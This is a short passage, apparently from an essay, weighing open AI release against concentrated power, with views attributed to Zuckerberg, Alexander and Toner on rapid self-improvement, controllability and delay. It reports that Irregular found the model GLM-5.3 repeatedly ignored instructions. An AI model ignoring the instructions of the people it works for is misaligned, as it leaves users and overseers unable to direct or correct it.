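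Zuckerberg is the main exception, since he argues that the possibility of rapid self-improvement is a reason to spread AI widely. Alexander saw it as a reason not to, because he was much less confident that anyone could control such a system.

The case for openness as a protection against concentrated power is stronger if there is no hard takeoff and AI is easy to control, as Alexander himself accepted. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, a small sign that AI is not yet easy to control.

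Toner acknowledged that the argument for delay also depends on gradual progress. A lag of several months gives defenders time to repair software if the next model is somewhat better than the last, but it would be of little use if each month brought several new dangers.
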